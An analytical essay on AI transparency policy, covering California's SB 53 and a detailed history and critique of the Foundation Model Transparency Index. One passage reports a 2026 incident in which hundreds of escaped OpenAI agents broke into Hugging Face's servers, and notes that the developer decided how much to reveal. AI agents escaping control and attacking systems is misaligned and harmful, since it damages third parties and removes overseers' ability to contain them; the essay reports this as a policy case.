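California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, is the first major American attempt at such a mandate for AI safety. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It draws on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which proposed an approach called "trust but verify". According to the text of the act quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), lawmakers found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

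The law requires large developers to do three main things:

- They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes this as a duty on every large developer of the most advanced models.
- They must send the state confidential quarterly reports on catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI, as *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) explains.
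- They must report critical safety incidents to the state, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The duty to follow the framework matters most for accountability, because it turns a company's public promise into a legal obligation. Publication also lets outsiders track the promises. *Silent Revision* (2026), for example, measures undisclosed changes to developers' safety frameworks, which outsiders could not do if the frameworks were private.

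Checking whether a company keeps its promises is much harder. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* also notes that the law does not require outside evaluation and that companies' reports may be hard to verify, though it argues that companies have only weak incentives to mislead.

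The Hugging Face attack exposed another gap. *California's first AI-safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials said the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold. *Media Monitor* puts that threshold at more than 50 deaths or injuries, $1 billion in damage, or deception by a model that materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in by hundreds of escaped agents is the sort of warning a regulator would want before a catastrophe, but the law let OpenAI decide how much to reveal about it.

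Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend the general approach in *Trust but Verify*, a November report from the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute. They argue that governments may entrench bad rules if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check their claims.

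The report nevertheless concedes that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. These are large gaps in a system meant to provide verification. The report's contributors are well informed but not detached. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, also co-wrote the earlier California report, and one member of the writing group has since joined Anthropic.

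SB 53 is also a test of the transparency-washing charge. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after industry lobbying. That looks like disclosure replacing stronger rules. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute is more favorable. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), he calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

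Later events give Bailey some support. In September 2026, amid alarm over the hacking incidents, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules that revived parts of the vetoed bill, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). California has also passed laws setting standards for independent audits of AI, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. SB 53 therefore did not prevent stronger measures. But the push for those measures came from incidents that the law had not required OpenAI to report, so the measures are weak evidence that mandatory disclosure leads to better rules.

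### Starting from the reader

In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue that companies should start by asking who will use the information they disclose. Investors need it to decide where to put money, governments to write and enforce rules, and civil society groups to protect people's rights. A benchmark score that helps an AI researcher may mean nothing to an investor. They also want companies to report on a regular schedule and in comparable formats, so that readers can follow changes over time. They have a stake in this, since Wallace works for Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that has drafted its own disclosure recommendations, and Allison-Hope consults for it.

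Their approach makes the argument that accountability depends on transparency more precise. After the July attack, Hugging Face needed technical details quickly enough to secure its servers. Regulators needed records showing what the agents had done and when OpenAI could have noticed. Other developers needed to know how the agents had escaped, ideally before the same thing happened to them. A thorough public report published weeks later could still have come too late to help some of them.

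## Why the authors chose a public score

By the autumn of 2023 hardly anyone in AI opposed transparency. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2019 review by Jobin and colleagues, who examined 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines and found transparency in 85 percent of them, more often than any other principle. But many of the people who endorsed it did not say what a company should disclose. An appendix to the index paper collects their statements:

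- Canada's voluntary code for generative AI asked developers to publish "sufficient information" for consumers to make informed decisions.
- China's rules told providers of generative AI to take "effective measures to increase transparency".
- Amazon used the word for contracts in plain language, while Anthropic used it for understanding the principles that an AI system follows.

Some campaigners, such as the Partnership on AI, had been more specific, recommending openness about the wages and pay structure of data workers. The index team wanted that precision for every topic. A developer earns the data size point only by giving a figure to at least one significant digit, such as 4 trillion tokens. For the data sources point, it must name websites, databases or suppliers, and "sourced from the Internet" is not enough. OpenAI described GPT-4's data only as public and licensed, so it did not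 earn the data sources point.

Researchers had already designed standard forms for companies to fill in, such as datasheets for datasets and model cards for models, but companies had adopted them unevenly. By doing the assessment themselves, Bommasani and colleagues could cover a company whether or not it wanted to take part and compare it with its rivals.

### Earlier rankings and "Evaluation for Change"

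The team borrowed the format from indexes such as the Human Development Index, which combines measures of health, education and income. A closer example is the index from Ranking Digital Rights, a research group that also scores technology companies, in its case on policies and practices affecting users' privacy and freedom of expression. Ranking companies might bring change faster than ranking countries, because a company can publish a missing policy in days, while a government needs years to raise life expectancy.

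Bommasani and colleagues valued indexes because a single number lets non-specialists follow a complicated subject and repeated editions show who has improved. They also acknowledged that indexes can be reductive and subjective, since someone has to choose the indicators and their weights.

The belief that measurement can change behavior came from an earlier essay, *Evaluation for Change* (Bommasani, 2022). Most researchers treat a test of AI as a lens, which succeeds if it helps people understand a model. Bommasani wanted them to see it also as a force, which succeeds only if it changes what people build next. A test gains this force when others adopt it. For example, ImageNet, a benchmark for image recognition, became so authoritative that one model's results on it in 2012 set off the deep learning boom.

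Bommasani thought that money and computing power were shaping language models far more than tests were. Developers of 30 prominent models had covered only 17.9 percent of the test scenarios in HELM, so they were not competing on the same measures. The index was an attempt to use measurement to influence some of the richest companies in the field.

In the essay, Bommasani reasoned that a benchmark's power is legitimate, at least at first, because researchers choose to use it. That argument does not apply to the index, because the team did not need the ten companies' consent to score them. The team's authority had to come from the quality of the indicators and from the willingness of journalists, customers and lawmakers to use the results.

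### How the score was supposed to work

Bommasani and colleagues expected comparison to put pressure on companies. A company that disclosed less than its rivals would be criticized, and campaigners and regulators would notice if no company disclosed anything about a topic.

The researchers also wanted the index to help the teams responsible for ethics and safety inside the companies. They believed that companies sometimes withheld information simply because nobody had asked whether to publish it. The teams could use the index as a checklist, and its explanation of why each indicator matters as arguments to present to their managers.

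Lawmakers could adapt the index's definitions and its discussion of borderline cases to write more precise disclosure rules. The European Parliament's draft AI Act, for instance, required a summary of copyrighted training data, a requirement the team considered too vague. Lawmakers could also use the scores to see where companies were unlikely to disclose anything voluntarily.

The case for a public score assumed that companies could disclose more without seriously damaging their businesses. Of the 100 indicators, 82 were each met by at least one developer and 71 by more than one, yet the highest total for any single developer was 54. Bommasani and colleagues argued that a company is unlikely to do itself serious harm by publishing what a competitor already publishes.

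The argument is reasonable for each indicator separately but weaker for all 82 together, because the companies had different business models. Twenty of the indicators, including those for model size, energy use and access to the training data, were satisfied only by open developers. A closed company could disclose some of these, such as energy use, without changing its business, but it could not release its weights and stay closed. Closed developers had between them satisfied the other 62, so even OpenAI, which scored highest among them with 48, had room to improve without imitating Meta or Hugging Face.

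### What earns a point

The wage indicator shows most clearly that the scores measure disclosure. A developer earns the point by reporting what it pays data workers, even if that is one cent an hour or nothing. A developer that pays $20 an hour but doesn't disclose it gets no point. In 2023 only Anthropic and Hugging Face earned the point, and Hugging Face's model had relied on volunteers.

The score measures disclosure, and Bommasani and colleagues warned readers not to treat it as a measure of responsibility. A company can therefore get credit for disclosing even a wage of one cent. Unions, journalists and other outsiders can confirm, praise or object to a wage only if they know what it is. People who see only the ranking may still take a high score as proof of good conduct.

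The team counted only public information because it cared about accountability to the public and wanted others to be able to check its work, although customers and governments may know more. For each indicator, researchers searched the developer's website for set keywords in a private browser window and read the first ten results. They also consulted a list of central documents for each model. They generally stopped once they found conclusive evidence.

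The researchers chose yes-or-no scoring to reduce subjective judgment, after using a five-step scale in their June 2023 study of the draft EU law. Yes-or-no scoring loses detail, because a developer gets one point whether it barely meets the standard or publishes far more, and zero whether it just misses the standard or publishes nothing. For example, no company earned the point for training compute in 2023, although several had published enough for outsiders to estimate it. The team split complex topics into several indicators to limit this problem, and usually rounded up when a disclosure seemed to deserve half a point.

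That generosity made the index easier to game. Bommasani and colleagues foresaw that a company might add trivial details on the easiest indicators, or explain why it does not share something instead of sharing it. They advised readers to read the scores alongside other measures of a company's conduct.

### The October 2023 critique

Eight days after the index came out, Nathan Lambert, SE Gyges, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron attacked its concept and accuracy in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert, 2023). EleutherAI also published the critique and later revised its copy. The four disclosed that they had either worked on BLOOMZ, the model the index used to score Hugging Face, or belonged to institutions that had.

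Their main charge was that the index measures how well a company documents a commercial product. BLOOMZ was a research project whose creators released the weights and data. In the critics' view, questions about banning users or hearing their appeals make sense for a paid service but not for a model that anyone can download. They counted more than ten questions that did not apply to BLOOMZ. A comparison with GPT-4 on some of the index's groups of indicators shows how much this matters:

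| Group of indicators | Points available | GPT-4 | BLOOMZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Data labor | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Data access | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Methods | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Model basics | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Risks | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Model mitigations | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Usage policy | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Model behavior policy | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Impact | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| **Whole index** | **100** | **48** | **53** |

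BLOOMZ had a large lead on the questions about how it was built, but lost most of it on those about risks, safeguards and policies. The critics are right that the two groups of policy questions favor a company running a service. Their objection to the impact questions, such as what share of applications falls in each market sector, is weaker. An open developer can't easily answer these, but no closed developer answered them either, so they did not affect the ranking.

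Bommasani and colleagues deliberately included distribution and use because AI affects society most directly when people use it. They wrote that an open developer could be fully transparent by explaining what it does and does not monitor. In correspondence quoted by EleutherAI, they said they would award points to a developer that disclosed that it did not store or sell user data. The critics thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to deny in writing everything someone might ask about. That complaint is fair for a volunteer project but weaker when it comes from a company with a legal department.

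The critics also objected to counting warnings about harm as transparency. They compared this to calling a gun company more transparent because it hands out pamphlets on firearm injuries. The index gives points for both general essays about risk and the results of a company's own safety tests. The comparison works for the essays, which anyone could write, but not for the test results, which outsiders can't see unless the company publishes them.

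### Errors in the index and in the critique

Both sides made factual mistakes. The critics said that the index wrongly marked BLOOMZ as not disclosing who owned the computers used to train it, because the BLOOMZ paper gives this information. The index did deny BLOOMZ that point. The critics said this was because the team had excluded open-access papers, but the team's list of documents includes the BLOOMZ paper. If the paper does give the information, the researchers missed it or judged it insufficient.

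BLOOMZ earned six of the index's ten points for data, more than any other model, and both points for data access, though the critics also said that the index marked it as not sharing details of its data. The two sides actually disagreed about documentation inherited from BLOOM. Bommasani and colleagues accepted that BLOOM's creators had recorded copyright, licenses and personal information for its data, but found no equivalent for the data added to make BLOOMZ. The critics replied that the model's documentation linked to those details.

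Two of the original charges were mistaken. Lambert wrote that BLOOMZ had lost points for not disclosing the pay and location of the people who prepared its data, but it had earned both points. EleutherAI's revised copy omits that passage. The original also said that the index did not reward releasing weights, and the revision includes an apology for overlooking the point given for full access to the model.

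The critics still had a better argument after this correction. Access to the weights and the training data, which they considered most fundamental, accounts for only three points out of 100. The researchers replied that releasing weights helps a developer earn five other points, such as those for a change log and a policy on retiring old models. But GPT-4 earned all five even though OpenAI kept its weights secret.

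The critics rescored BLOOMZ from 53 percent to 87, later revised to 85. Missed facts probably explain only a small part of that difference. Much of it seems to come from the dispute over which questions should apply, including at least seven points the critics thought BLOOMZ deserved because its license covered the matter.

The critics' complaint about simplification holds up better. Every indicator has equal weight, so splitting a topic into several questions makes it count for more. A company can earn separate points, for example, for describing a model's limitations, demonstrating them and letting outsiders evaluate them. Bommasani and colleagues promised to discuss the shortcomings of their weighting in the paper's limitations section, but that section explains only why they split topics, not how splitting them affects the total score. The critics also wanted error bars to reflect disagreements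 between scorers. The paper gives an overall rate of agreement but no margin of error for any company, so a reader can't tell whether a gap of one or two points reflects a real difference.

The paper has two inconsistencies that the critics did not mention, though neither changes a total score. Its summary says that no company earned the point for reducing copyrighted material in its data, but BLOOMZ has that point in the detailed scores. The summary also says that two developers demonstrated their models' limitations, but according to the scores, only Cohere did.

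### Gaming and the "pay-to-win" charge

The critics predicted that companies would game the index by hiring people to write documents of little value, which would benefit large companies and leave independent researchers behind. They cited Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target.

Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2025) conceded part of this in the journal version of *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. In a new passage on "uneven costs", they wrote that companies with bigger legal teams or more documentation staff are likely to do better, and urged caution about using the results to the detriment of particular companies. The passage does not mention the critique. They kept the earlier passages on gaming and yes-or-no scoring, and repeated both inconsistencies. Lambert reported that Shayne Longpre, one of the index's authors, had responded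 more directly, privately acknowledging flaws in the method but preferring to do something about transparency despite them.

The results so far do not fit well with the prediction that companies with more resources would score higher. Amazon, one of the largest companies in the 2023 index, came last. In 2025 the much smaller companies Writer and AI21 Labs scored well above Google, Meta and OpenAI. A company may need staff to score well, but the biggest companies had plenty and chose not to assign them to this work.

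Critics also feared that the indicator on detecting AI-generated content would tempt developers to promote detectors that don't work. OpenAI instead earned the point in 2024 by disclosing that it had withdrawn its detector.

### How the companies responded

The 2024 edition offers the best evidence that a public score can lead companies to disclose more. In their reports, the 14 developers each disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Staff at each company had to consider the full list of questions, much as the team had hoped. The companies probably would not have published all of this information if the researchers had not asked for the reports.

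But the 2024 edition covered only developers that cooperated, which excluded two of the original ten. The reports also don't show whether any developer changed how it pays workers or tests models. Disclosure through these reports also came to depend on the researchers continuing to request information and the companies continuing to provide it.

In 2025 some major companies submitted no report, and the average score fell. Five of the scored companies, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models. All five finished in the middle of the table, with scores from 31 to 46. Wan and colleagues suggested that such companies finish there because they want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but gain little from leading.

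If that is right, a company that scores 40 faces little pressure from the comparison when its direct rivals have similar scores. The top three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, which may care more about documentation than consumers do. This fits the incentive explanation, which remains a conjecture. The stricter 2025 indicators and companies' worries about competition and security could also have lowered the scores.

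### Influence on legislation

The index team has also claimed that it influenced the EU's AI Act and a proposed US law, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act. The timing makes this possible. EU negotiators were still working on the AI Act when the index appeared, and Representatives Anna Eshoo and Don Beyer introduced the US bill two months later, in December 2023.

The EU law gives the claim only limited support. The final act requires developers to document matters that the index also covers, including a model's architecture, training compute and energy use. But the Parliament's draft already included duties on data and computing before the index existed. The final act also left gaps that the team had seen in the draft, as it does not require developers to disclose data workers' wages or publish usage statistics. Much of the required documentation goes to regulators or to companies building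 on a model, whereas developers earn points on the index only for information they publish.

The US bill is closer to the index in name and purpose. It would have directed the Federal Trade Commission to set standards for what developers disclose about their training data and models. Senators had proposed requiring disclosure of training data, limitations and safety before the index came out, so the similarity does not prove that the index influenced the bill. The bill did not pass before that Congress ended in January 2025.

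The team's influence is easier to trace in California, where SB 53 drew on the 2025 policy report that Bommasani co-wrote. This is evidence that Bommasani influenced the law, though not necessarily that the score did.
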